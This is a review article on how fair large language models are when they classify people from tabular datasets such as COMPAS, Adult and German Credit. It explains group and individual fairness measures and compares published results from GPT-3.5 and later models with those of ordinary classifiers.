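# Group and individual fairness of large language models on tabular decision datasets

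## How a table row becomes a decision, and how its fairness is measured

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write more. It can read a short description of a person, such as a loan applicant's age, job, savings and requested sum, and answer "good risk" or "bad risk". Banks, courts, hospitals and schools keep this sort of information in tables with one person per row. A table that also records a yes-or-no outcome to predict, such as whether the applicant repaid, is a tabular decision dataset.

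Predictions from such tables usually come from ordinary classifiers, which predate language models and learn from the table alone. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features, a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and a small neural network passes the features through a few layers of weighted sums. A language model also draws on whatever its training text contained about jobs, crimes and illnesses, and about the kinds of people associated with them. This can help when there are few records to learn from, but it can also carry stereotypes into the decision.

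Researchers test these decisions for fairness in two ways. Group fairness compares outcomes between groups, such as the approval rates of men and women. Individual fairness concerns single people, for instance whether the same applicant would get the same answer with a different sex on the form. The results so far conflict. *Fairness of ChatGPT* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) concluded that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was fairer overall than small classifiers. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested the same model, partly on the same data, and mostly found larger gaps between groups than ordinary classifiers produced. The two studies used different prompts and somewhat different measures, so these need to be explained before the results.

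### From a row to a prompt

A language model reads text, so someone has to write the row out as text, a step that researchers call serialization. The prompt that Li and colleagues used for COMPAS, a file of criminal defendants in Florida, has the typical parts. Here it is in condensed form, for a 34-year-old Black man facing a felony battery charge:

| Part of the prompt | What it holds |
|---|---|
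| Task instruction | Decide whether this person will reoffend within two years of a first arrest; reply 0 for no or 1 for yes |
| Solved examples | Four other defendants, each with nine feature values and the correct answer |
| Feature description | The meaning of x1 to x9: sex, age, race, three counts of criminal charges, the type and degree of the charge, and a risk score from 1 to 10 |
| Question | "x1: Male, x2: 34, x3: Black", then zeros for the three counts, battery, F for felony, a risk score of 3, and a blank for the answer |

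Whatever the model writes in the blank is the decision.

Other teams write the row differently. Liu and colleagues put each feature on its own line with its name, as in "priors count: 13", and give no separate description. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed template to turn the row into a few English sentences about "this defendant". A prompt can therefore present the same person as a list of codes, a list of named features or a few sentences. Experiments with loan data have tested whether the format changes the decision.

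Two studies that report results on COMPAS can also set rather different tasks, because they choose different features. The ninth feature in the prompt above is itself a prediction, the risk score that the COMPAS software had already given the defendant. Liu and colleagues also include a risk rating, while Pan and colleagues leave it out. A model given the score can simply follow it, which passes any racial skew in the score into the answer. Without the score, the model has to work from age, charges and criminal history.

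A language model can make these predictions in three common ways. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains no solved examples, so any link the model draws between the features and the outcome comes from its earlier training. Few-shot use adds some examples to the prompt. Li and colleagues used four, because they found that ChatGPT needed examples to make accurate predictions in these fields. Liu and colleagues used fifty, which they drew at random from the training data for each new record. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on the rows of the table. A fine-tuned model has had the same chance to learn from the data as an ordinary classifier, but a zero-shot model has not, which matters when comparing its results with the classifier's.

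Turning the reply into a decision is usually easy, but some replies contain no decision. Pan and colleagues prepared 5,000 COMPAS records, each in two versions that differed in the defendant's race. One of their three models returned refusals for most of the defendants when it had to answer without reasoning first, and only 1,430 pairs were usable. A fairness figure for that model covers only the defendants it judged, who may not resemble the rest.

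### The datasets

Six datasets recur in this research. The figures for the first four come from Li and colleagues, and those for the last two come from *Fairway* (2020), a paper on building fair software.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 3,404 US students, after cleaning | Reading score above or below 500 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida | New arrest within two years | Race |
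| German Credit | 1,000 bank customers | Good or bad credit risk | Sex |
| Heart Disease | 303 patients | Heart disease present or absent | Sex |
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income over $50,000 a year | Sex, sometimes race |
| Taiwan credit default | 30,000 credit card customers | Default on the next payment | Sex |

The sensitive attribute is the feature across which a study tests fairness.

**PISA** is an international school test, and the 2009 file has 29 features on the students' backgrounds and schooling. The cut at 500 points is a researcher's choice, which Li and colleagues took from *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). That paper compared fairness measures on several education datasets and found that both the grade threshold and the choice of measure mattered.

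**COMPAS** is named after the software that scored its defendants in 2013 and 2014. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reports that the file was assembled to audit that software for racial bias, and that COMPAS and Adult are the most popular datasets in fairness research. Studies differ in how they filter the file and how they group defendants by race. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026), for example, uses 6,172 defendants. Li and colleagues kept only Black and white defendants, who make up 85% of the file. Liu and colleagues compared African-American defendants with everyone else, and Pan and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else. A Hispanic defendant is therefore excluded from the first comparison, grouped with white defendants in the second, and grouped with Black defendants in the third.

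**German Credit** is small and old, and many of its features are coarse categories such as "little" for savings. The original file combines sex and marital status in one field, so researchers must separate them before testing fairness by sex.

The **Heart Disease** dataset is even smaller. Researchers normally use 14 of its 76 features. Li and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, which gives a test set of about 90 patients here, so changing one decision shifts a percentage by more than one point. They also caution that sex may be relevant to the diagnosis, in which case a decision that depends on it is not obviously unfair.

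**Adult** comes from the 1994 US census. Its prediction task is a stand-in for decisions in which income and social position matter. It differs from a real loan or sentencing decision because nobody grants or refuses anything based on the prediction.

The **Taiwan credit default** dataset followed a wave of credit card defaults there. Each row has a credit limit, six months of bills and payments, and the cardholder's sex, age, education and marital status. Of the six datasets, it most resembles a file that a bank might use to audit itself.

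### Comparing groups

Suppose a model decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women, and that the test data record who would in fact repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 54 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 16 | 10 |
| All approvals | 70 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 |

Let $A$ be the group, $Y$ the real outcome (1 for repaying) and $\hat{Y}$ the decision (1 for approval). The simplest measure is the **statistical parity gap**, the difference between the groups in the share of people who get the positive decision:

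$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{men}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{women})|$$

The model approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women, so the gap is 20 points. This measure is easy to apply because it needs no information about who would repay, but that also makes it easy to criticize. A perfect model would approve exactly the 60 men and 50 women who will repay, and it would still show a gap of 10 points. That gap equals the difference in base rates, the share of each group that really has the outcome. Conversely, a bank could reduce the gap to zero by approving the 60 men who will repay and 60 women chosen at random. On average, 20 of the 50 creditworthy women would then go without a loan, and 30 women would get one they could not repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes both objections, crediting them to earlier work, and proposes two measures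 that take the real outcome into account.

The first of these leads to the **equal opportunity gap**, which considers only the people who would repay and compares their chances of approval. Statisticians call this chance the true positive rate:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{men}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{women})|$$

The loan goes to 54 of the 60 men who would repay it (90%) and 40 of the 50 women who would repay it (80%), a gap of 10 percentage points.

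**Equalized odds** is a stricter requirement. It asks for equal true positive rates and also for equal false positive rates, the false positive rate being the share of approvals among people who would default:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{men}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{women}), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

The model approves 16 of the 40 men who would default (40%) and 10 of the 50 women who would default (20%). The gap in false positive rates is therefore 20 points, compared with 10 points for true positive rates. Some studies report both gaps. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) and others report only the larger, which is 20 points for this model.

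The **accuracy gap** is the difference in the share of correct decisions:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=\text{men}) - P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=\text{women})|$$

The model is right about 78 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, an accuracy gap of 2 points. Of its 22 mistakes about men, 16 are loans to applicants who will default and 6 are refusals of applicants who would have repaid. Its 20 mistakes about women are split evenly between the two kinds. Accuracy counts both kinds equally, although they affect the applicant very differently.

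The same 200 decisions therefore yield gaps of 20, 10, 20 and 2 points, all correctly calculated, depending on the fairness measure. When base rates differ between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure can also widen it on another, a conflict central to the long dispute over COMPAS.

Group gaps mean little unless accuracy is reported with them, because a model that approves everyone has no parity gap and satisfies equalized odds. In the zero-shot test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rated about 98% of both men and women in German Credit as good risks. Its parity gap was under half a percentage point, but its accuracy was close to chance.

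Papers also differ in whether they report the sign of a gap. Li and colleagues publish absolute differences, which show the size of a gap but not which group is disadvantaged. Liu and colleagues subtract the majority group's rate from the minority group's, so a negative number means the minority gets positive decisions less often.

The equal opportunity gap also depends on which outcome is called positive. Hardt and colleagues think of the positive outcome as the advantageous one, such as getting a loan or a college place, and for loans this choice seems natural. But suppose someone codes default as 1 and treats refusal as the "positive" decision. The true positive rate is then the share of future defaulters whom the model refuses, which is 24 of 40 men (60%) and 40 of 50 women (80%). The equal opportunity gap doubles from 10 points to 20, even though the model's decisions are the same. The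 parity gap and the accuracy gap don't change, and neither does the equalized odds figure, because recoding only swaps its two components.

Studies of COMPAS differ in which outcome they code as positive. Li and colleagues code reoffending as 1, so their true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the model flags. Liu and colleagues do not state their coding, but in their zero-shot test GPT-3.5 gives the positive label to 40% of African-American defendants and 82% of the others, which makes sense only if "positive" means "did not reoffend". Their equal opportunity gap therefore compares how often the model is right about people who did not reoffend. The choice of coding can change the gap substantially. With one of the prompts that Li and colleagues tried, the gap between Black and white defendants was 32 points among those who reoffended and 18 points among those who did not. The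 two papers' equal opportunity figures for COMPAS therefore measure different quantities. Liu and colleagues' measure corresponds to the false positive gap in Li and colleagues' results.

Every measure here except statistical parity also treats the recorded outcome as the truth. In COMPAS, that outcome is an arrest. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the example of a city that sends more police to some neighbourhoods, so people there collect more arrest records without breaking the law more often. A model could predict these records perfectly, and so satisfy equalized odds, while reproducing the pattern of policing.

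### Comparing individuals

Group measures use each person's group, outcome and decision. They ignore the rest of the row, so they cannot show whether two applicants with nearly the same finances got different decisions.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, took that as their starting point. Their principle is that a system should treat similar people similarly, and they gave it a mathematical form. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of each decision for person $x$, and let $d(x,y)$ be a number between 0 and 1 for how different persons $x$ and $y$ are with respect to the task. Then for every pair of people,

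$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The difficulty is the function $d$. Someone has to decide how far a nurse with small savings is from a builder with none, for the purpose of lending. Dwork and colleagues called this one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply the function and that it should be public. They also showed that their rule does not produce equal approval rates unless the groups themselves are similar under the chosen measure.

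Kusner and colleagues avoid the need for a distance between different people. They compare a person with the same person in a hypothetical world. A decision is **counterfactually fair** if it would have been the same had the individual belonged to another group. To write this as an equation, let $\hat{Y}_g(U)$ be the decision that the person would get as a member of group $g$. For someone who really belongs to group $a$ and has other features $x$, the chance of any decision $y$ must be the same in both worlds:

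$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_b(U)=y \mid a, x] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_a(U)=y \mid a, x]$$

This must hold for every other group $b$. $U$ stands for background causes that the table does not record, such as a driver's temperament. To check the equation, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what influences what. The analyst infers the likely values of $U$ from the person's record, changes the group, and recalculates every feature that the group influences. The language model then makes its second decision.

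Studies of language models nearly always skip the recalculation. Li and colleagues print Kusner's equation, but their test changes the recorded sex or race and keeps all other features as they were. Some definitions now build the shortcut in. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call a model counterfactually fair if its output stays the same for any two inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. The figure that comes out of such a test is the **flip rate**. For $N$ people,

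$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i(a) \ne \hat{y}_i(a')\right]$$

which is just the share of people whose decision changes when the one field changes. If switching the recorded sex alters 6 of the 200 loan decisions, the flip rate is 3%. Some decisions also change when nothing relevant has changed, so that work such as *Instability Floors* (2026), on medical agents, compares the flip rate with a noise floor.

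The flip rate is useful because anyone with access to the model can compute it without a causal theory or a record of who repaid. But it doesn't reflect the size of a change. If the model approves at 50%, raising an applicant's chance of approval from 55% to 95% produces no flip, while raising it from 49% to 51% does. Pan and colleagues therefore also report how far the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" move.

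More important, a model can have a flip rate of zero and still have large group gaps. Suppose the bank deletes sex from the prompt and the model still makes exactly the decisions in the table above. This can happen if other features, perhaps part-time work, are proxies, meaning that they reveal sex indirectly. Changing the recorded sex no longer changes the prompt, so the flip rate is zero, but the parity gap is still 20 points, and so is the gap in false positives. Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea of simply hiding the attribute, for this reason. The flip rate can also be zero when a model sees the attribute but doesn't use it. The logistic regression that Li and colleagues trained on German Credit had a flip rate of exactly zero and a parity gap of nearly 5 points.

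The flip rate can also rise without the parity gap widening, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Pan and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, both with immediate answers and with long reasoning before the decision. Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine cases, but the parity gap rose in four, fell in four and hardly moved in one. Among the new flips, 1,638 gave the "yes" to the male or white version of the person and 1,870 gave it to the other version, so an audit of group rates would have missed most of them.

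#### Why changing one field is not a causal counterfactual

The flip test changes a recorded attribute, such as sex, and leaves the other features as they are. But if a male applicant had been born a woman, his occupation, hours and salary might also have been different, partly because of discrimination. The test therefore detects only direct use of the recorded attribute and misses any influence it has through other features.

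Kusner and colleagues have an example that makes the problem precise. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Give each driver a number $X$ for the taste for red cars, and suppose that $X = A + U$, where $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and $U$ is aggressiveness. The accident risk is $U$ alone. Now take a member of the group with an aggressiveness of 2, whose taste for red cars is therefore 3, and try two ways of setting the price:

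| Pricing rule | Real record ($A=1$, $X=3$) | One field changed ($A=0$, $X=3$) | Causal counterfactual ($A=0$, $X=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price $= X$ | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Price $= X - A$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first rule ignores race and passes the flip test, yet it overcharges this driver for belonging to a group that likes red cars. The second uses race to subtract its influence on car choice, leaving the driver's real risk, so it is counterfactually fair but fails the flip test. The flip test is therefore weaker than the causal test, and in a case like this it also ranks the two rules in the wrong order. The example is deliberately simple, and nobody suggests that language models perform this subtraction. Still, it shows that a flip rate of zero does not prove counterfactual fairness, nor does a positive rate rule it out.

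How much this matters depends on the dataset. Dahal and Kacker measured how strongly the sensitive attribute is tied to each other feature using mutual information, which is zero when one feature reveals nothing about another. In Adult, sex has a mutual information of 0.27 with the "relationship" field, whose values include "husband" and "wife", and 0.12 with marital status. Changing only the sex in a husband's record produces a female husband, a combination that hardly occurs in real data, and the model may then be reacting to that oddity. Pan and colleagues avoid this particular contradiction because their text template for Adult omits the relationship field. In COMPAS and German Credit, the sensitive attribute's mutual information with any other feature is at most 0.05, and Dahal and Kacker consider it adequate to change only the sensitive attribute there.

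That conclusion is reasonable, but mutual information between pairs of features can miss an influence that several features carry together, and it measures association, not cause. Anderson and colleagues are more concerned about COMPAS. When one of their bias-reduction experiments backfired on that dataset, they suspected that features tied to race, which the flip had left unchanged, were the cause, but they did not test this.

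The obvious remedy is to use better counterfactuals, but they are hard to build. Anderson and colleagues prompted a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite each record as it would have looked had the person's race been different, changing only features that race could plausibly affect. They then checked the results against causal links that an algorithm had estimated from the data. On COMPAS, 23% of the rewritten records violated at least one of these links, as did 32% on a dataset of children with suspected urinary infections. The check is also imperfect, because the algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. There is no agreed causal model of real defendants or borrowers to check counterfactuals against, which is a large part of why researchers keep using the flip rate.

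## The case that language models are at least as fair as small trained models

An ordinary classifier learns whatever links the features to the outcome in its training data, including differences between groups. If girls read better than boys in the data, the classifier may give sex its own weight and apply it to every new student. A language model that sees only four solved examples has little chance to learn such a pattern from the table, and companies also tune their chat models not to discriminate. The language model might therefore rely less on the sensitive attribute, unless stereotypes from its training text have the opposite effect.

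Li and colleagues were the first to test this with one model across education, criminal justice, finance and health. When they posted the study in May 2023, the few existing measurements of fairness in language models concerned question answering, text generation and recommendations. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, which has long been superseded. OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026 on its *Deprecations* page, and by November no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown. The results are therefore of historical interest, but they remain the fullest early statement of the case.

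### How the test worked

Li and colleagues used a random 70% of each dataset to train two ordinary classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 and 64 units. On PISA, each classifier trained on about 2,400 students, while GPT-3.5 had only four of them in its prompt. The researchers set GPT-3.5's temperature to 0, which makes a model output its most likely answer instead of sampling among several.

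They wrote eight prompts, which differ mainly in the four examples.

| Prompt | The four solved examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Balanced | One for each combination of group and outcome |
| 2. Attribute removed | The same four as in the balanced prompt, without their sex or race |
| 3. Counterfactual pairs | Two people from one group, one with each outcome, and a copy of each with only the sex or race switched |
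| 4. Told to be unbiased | The same four as in the balanced prompt, plus an instruction to ignore sex or race |
| 5. Skewed | Two from one group, both with the negative outcome, and two from the other, both with the positive outcome |
| 6. Skewed the other way | As in prompt 5, with the groups swapped |
| 7. One group only | Four from one group, two with each outcome |
| 8. Other group only | Four from the other group, two with each outcome |

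Prompts 5 and 6 are the hardest test because the sensitive attribute perfectly predicts the answer in their examples. A model that learned from these examples the way a classifier learns from training data would sort people by sex or race.

### What the test found

These are the results for the balanced prompt, in percent for accuracy and the flip rate and in percentage points for the gaps.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | False positive gap | Flip rate |
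|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA, logistic regression | 66.3 | 33.5 | 24.6 | 39.6 | 21.0 |
| PISA, neural network | 62.3 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 23.3 |
| PISA, GPT-3.5 | 65.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 75.0 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| German Credit, neural network | 77.3 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| German Credit, GPT-3.5 | 53.7 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 25.4 | 1.7 |
| Heart Disease, logistic regression | 76.4 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
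| Heart Disease, neural network | 78.7 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| Heart Disease, GPT-3.5 | 75.3 | 16.7 | 11.8 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

The best evidence for this case comes from the PISA dataset. GPT-3.5 was almost as accurate as logistic regression, and its parity gap was much smaller, at 1.6 points versus 33.5. Switching the recorded sex changed GPT-3.5's prediction for 59 of the 1,021 test students, compared with 214 for logistic regression.

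The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. In the test set, 62% of the girls and 52% of the boys scored above 500. Logistic regression predicted a high score for 82% of the girls and 49% of the boys, widening the actual gap of 10 points to more than 33. GPT-3.5 predicted a high score for 66% of the girls and 64% of the boys. Both models predicted a high score for about 65% of students overall, so GPT-3.5's small gap did not come from giving nearly everyone the same answer.

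For the students, the difference is clearest among those who scored above 500 in reading. Logistic regression correctly identified 89% of these girls but only 64% of these boys. GPT-3.5 identified more of the boys (80%) but fewer of the girls (75%).

On **German Credit**, the small parity gap is weak evidence of fairness, because GPT-3.5 could hardly do the task. About 71% of the test customers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate than GPT-3.5 was with any of the eight prompts. With the balanced prompt, the model approved 64% of the good risks and 73% of the bad ones. Its false positive gap between men and women was far wider than either classifier's. Changing the recorded sex changed none of either classifier's decisions, but it changed 1.7% to 7.3% of GPT-3.5's, depending on the prompt.

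On Heart Disease, the results varied widely with the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 70.8%, when the prompt told the model to be unbiased, to 84.3%, with the counterfactual pairs. The parity gap ranged from 10 to 22 points and the false positive gap from 1 to 23.

The test set is too small to support strong conclusions about these differences. The reported percentages imply that only 32 of the 89 patients were women, so changing one woman's diagnosis moves the women's rate by 3 points. The equal opportunity gap is even less reliable because only six of those women had heart disease, and missing one of them would have lowered the women's true positive rate by 17 points. GPT-3.5 identified all six with every prompt, so the gap depended entirely on how many of the 34 men with heart disease it missed, which ranged from four to ten.

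A small parity gap isn't a sensible goal here, which supports Li and colleagues' caution about sex and diagnosis. In their test set, 60% of the men and 19% of the women had the disease, so a perfect diagnosis would have produced a parity gap of 41 points. The smallest gap any prompt produced, just under 10 points, came partly from missing nine sick men and flagging six healthy women.

### Skewed examples and fairness instructions

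Neither kind of change to the prompt had a consistent effect. On PISA, the parity gap averaged 5.6 points over the four skewed prompts and 1.7 over the four that Li and colleagues call unbiased. On German Credit, the gap was also larger with the skewed prompts, at 7.1 points compared with 3.1. But on Heart Disease and COMPAS, the skewed prompts gave a slightly smaller average gap.

On PISA, even when sex predicted the answer perfectly in the examples, the parity gap reached at most 8 points, less than half the neural network's. This suggests that the four examples influenced GPT-3.5 much less than a training set would influence a classifier. However, the skewed prompts also featured different people, and Li and colleagues report only one draw of each set, so some of the variation may come from who happened to be drawn.

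Telling the model to ignore sex or race is a cleaner experiment, since this prompt kept the balanced prompt's examples and added one sentence. If the model had followed the instruction, the flip rate should have dropped to about zero, but it rose from 5.8% to 7.4% on PISA and from 1.7% to 3.7% on German Credit, stayed at 5.6% on Heart Disease, and fell only slightly on COMPAS. Removing the attribute from the examples did no better overall, as the flip rate fell a little on PISA and rose on the other three datasets.

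The counterfactual pairs showed the model that switching the sex or race doesn't change the right answer. They reduced the parity gap on PISA to 0.08 points, the smallest in the study. But GPT-3.5 now predicted a high score for about 80% of the students, its accuracy fell to 63.3%, and the flip rate barely changed.

### Does the conclusion hold?

Li and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had better group fairness than the small models "in most cases", and much better individual fairness on every dataset except German Credit. They stressed that unfairness remained in all the models they tested.

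The claim about individual fairness is well supported on PISA and on COMPAS, where about 5% of GPT-3.5's decisions flipped, compared with 15% for logistic regression. "Much better" is too strong for Heart Disease, where switching the recorded sex changed GPT-3.5's diagnosis for three to eight patients, depending on the prompt, compared with six for logistic regression and ten for the neural network.

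Whether group fairness was better "in most cases" depends on how one counts. Comparing each of the eight prompts with each of the two classifiers on the parity, equal opportunity and false positive gaps gives 48 comparisons per dataset. GPT-3.5 had the smaller gap in all 48 on PISA, 22 on Heart Disease, 11 on German Credit and one on COMPAS, or 43% overall. The claim has more support if we count only the smallest gap on each of the paper's six group measures. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap in 14 of 24 cases across the four datasets, but this count includes eight GPT-3.5 results for each measure and only two from the classifiers.

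The case for group fairness therefore rests mostly on PISA. The study has no repeated runs or error bars, but sampling error among the test students cannot explain the difference between parity gaps of 1.6 and 33.5 points. With roughly 500 students of each sex, chance could shift a gap by only about 6 points.

The weakness of this comparison is its baseline. Le Quy and colleagues had trained four ordinary classifiers on the same PISA students, also with a 70/30 split, and found parity gaps between 0.2 and 7.7 points. The smallest gap means little, because that classifier barely did better than chance when both outcomes were weighted equally. But naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another, had a gap of 3.2 points and an accuracy of 66.2%, about the same as Li and colleagues' logistic regression. Le Quy and colleagues' neural network had a gap of 7.7 points, compared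 with 17.9 for Li and colleagues' network.

Le Quy and colleagues did not test logistic regression, and neither paper explains why the gaps differ so much, but training a classifier on this dataset does not normally produce a parity gap above 30 points. GPT-3.5 was about as fair between the sexes as a decent ordinary classifier on PISA, which supports "at least as fair" but not the twentyfold advantage that the results table seems to show. Le Quy and colleagues did not measure flip rates, so this comparison does not change those results.

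### Newer results in the same direction

Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite about GPT-3.5 itself, but some studies of later models at least partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name and found almost equal approval rates for names associated with Black and white Americans.

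*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) describes an earlier clinical study in which GPT-4 was fairer across race, sex and age than trained models. But GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate, so this result partly shares the weakness of the German Credit result.

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) comes closest to showing that language models can be fairer without being less accurate. The task was to predict what housing, if any, 471 clients of a homelessness charity would obtain. A random forest had wider parity gaps than the Llama language models in all the main comparisons, although Llama without fine-tuning was mostly far less accurate. A fine-tuned Llama that was also given summaries of the outreach workers' notes was more accurate than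 the forest, at 68.6% against 61.2%, and fairer. Its average equal opportunity gap, adapted to four possible outcomes, was 2.1 points against 7.1. However, the forest was not given the notes, and the test set held only about 70 people.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, with 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt, had smaller parity gaps than ordinary classifiers without bias correction on the three tasks that compared men and women. It had larger gaps on the three tasks that compared people by race or age, and it was less accurate on all six. Overall, the paper favours the ordinary classifiers.

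## The case that language models bring social bias into the decision

If a language model's answers differ sharply between men and women even when the prompt contains no solved examples, the difference must come from its earlier training, which was mostly on human writing that includes stereotypes. Liu and colleagues based their study of GPT-3.5 on this reasoning. They concluded that the model inherits social biases from its training text and relies on them when it classifies people, which makes it less fair than a classifier trained only on the table.

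### The experiments on Adult

The study appeared in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, and covers Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network with three hidden layers, and ran every experiment five times. To find out how much of the gap comes from the language model itself, they tested it with no examples, both with and without sex or race in the data; with fifty examples, labeled either correctly or wrongly; and after fine-tuning on the training data.

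The argument is based mostly on the Adult results. On COMPAS, GPT-3.5 without examples also had wider gaps than both classifiers, and on German Credit it classified nearly everyone as a good risk. In the table below, a high earner is someone with an income over $50,000. Rates are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Setting | Accuracy, women / men | Predicted high earners, women / men | Parity gap | High earners recognized, women / men | Equal opportunity gap |
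|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incomes | – | 13 / 30 | 17 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 89.8 / 74.2 | 6.5 / 46.4 | 39.9 | 35.7 / 84.0 | 48.3 |
| The same, sex deleted | – | – | 28.7 | – | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fifty examples | 89.9 / 78.1 | 8.2 / 33.9 | 25.7 | 42.9 / 70.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5, fifty examples with flipped labels | 68.2 / 61.4 | 39.6 / 54.5 | 14.8 | 80.0 / 76.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 91.5 / 79.9 | 7.9 / 26.9 | 19.0 | 47.6 / 61.3 | 13.7 |
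| Random forest | 91.4 / 82.2 | 7.5 / 26.9 | 19.5 | 45.7 / 65.2 | 19.5 |
| Neural network | 91.7 / 81.9 | 8.1 / 25.0 | 16.9 | 49.0 / 61.4 | 12.3 |

The paper does not print the actual incomes, but they follow from its other figures. For a group with base rate $p$, true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of predicted high earners is $s = pt + (1-p)f$ and the accuracy is $a = pt + (1-p)(1-f)$. Adding the two equations and solving for the base rate gives

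$$p = \frac{a+s-1}{2t-1}$$

which comes to about 30% for men and 13% for women.

Without examples, GPT-3.5 recognized 84% of the high-earning men and only 36% of the high-earning women. Fifty examples narrowed both gaps, mostly because the model predicted high incomes for fewer men, but the gaps stayed wider than those of either classifier.

The test set was small, and the published percentages are consistent with it having only 42 high-earning women, of whom GPT-3.5 correctly classified 15 when given no examples. With so few women, chance could move an equal opportunity gap by about 15 points in either direction, and the five repeated runs do not capture this uncertainty. A gap of 48 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the forest, the network and the fine-tuned model could be.

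Liu and colleagues caution that they tested one model, GPT-3.5, with one type of prompt per experiment, and that other models might behave differently. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but their way of interpreting zero-shot results is still used in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, which treats GPT-4o-mini's answers without examples as the model's inherent behaviour.

### How much of the gap reflects real incomes

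Men in Adult did earn more, so a model could have a wide gap simply because it has learned this. The trained classifiers' parity gaps of 17 and 20 points, close to the real difference, give an idea of how wide. These classifiers also identified a smaller share of the high earners among women than among men, as one would expect if they had learned the base rates. If women with a given job and education are less likely than comparable men to be high earners, fewer of them reach the threshold for a "high" prediction, and some who do earn that much are missed.

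GPT-3.5 went well beyond this, mainly in its predictions about men. It predicted high incomes for 6.5% of the women, slightly below the classifiers' 8%, but for 46% of the men. Of the men, 30% had high incomes, and the classifiers predicted 25% to 27%. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for about 30% of the men with lower incomes, compared with 10% for the forest. Accurate information about incomes cannot explain that. The model gave too much weight either to being male or to something common among men, such as being a husband.

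*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found a similar exaggeration in another task. When language models invented workers for 41 occupations, they included too few women in male-dominated occupations and too many in female-dominated ones, compared with US labour statistics.

A more direct way to separate knowledge from bias is to compare people whose real chances are the same. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) made this comparison by race, using 17 language models and 160,000 people from the 2018 census survey, on an income task that closely follows Adult. The models were given no examples and estimated each person's probability of having a high income. Two of them, the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, scored Black people on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. The other models showed no such striking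 differences, and some that had not gone through instruction tuning overestimated Black people's chances. So some language models add a bias beyond the base rates, but most of those tested did not add a large one.

### Where the bias could have come from

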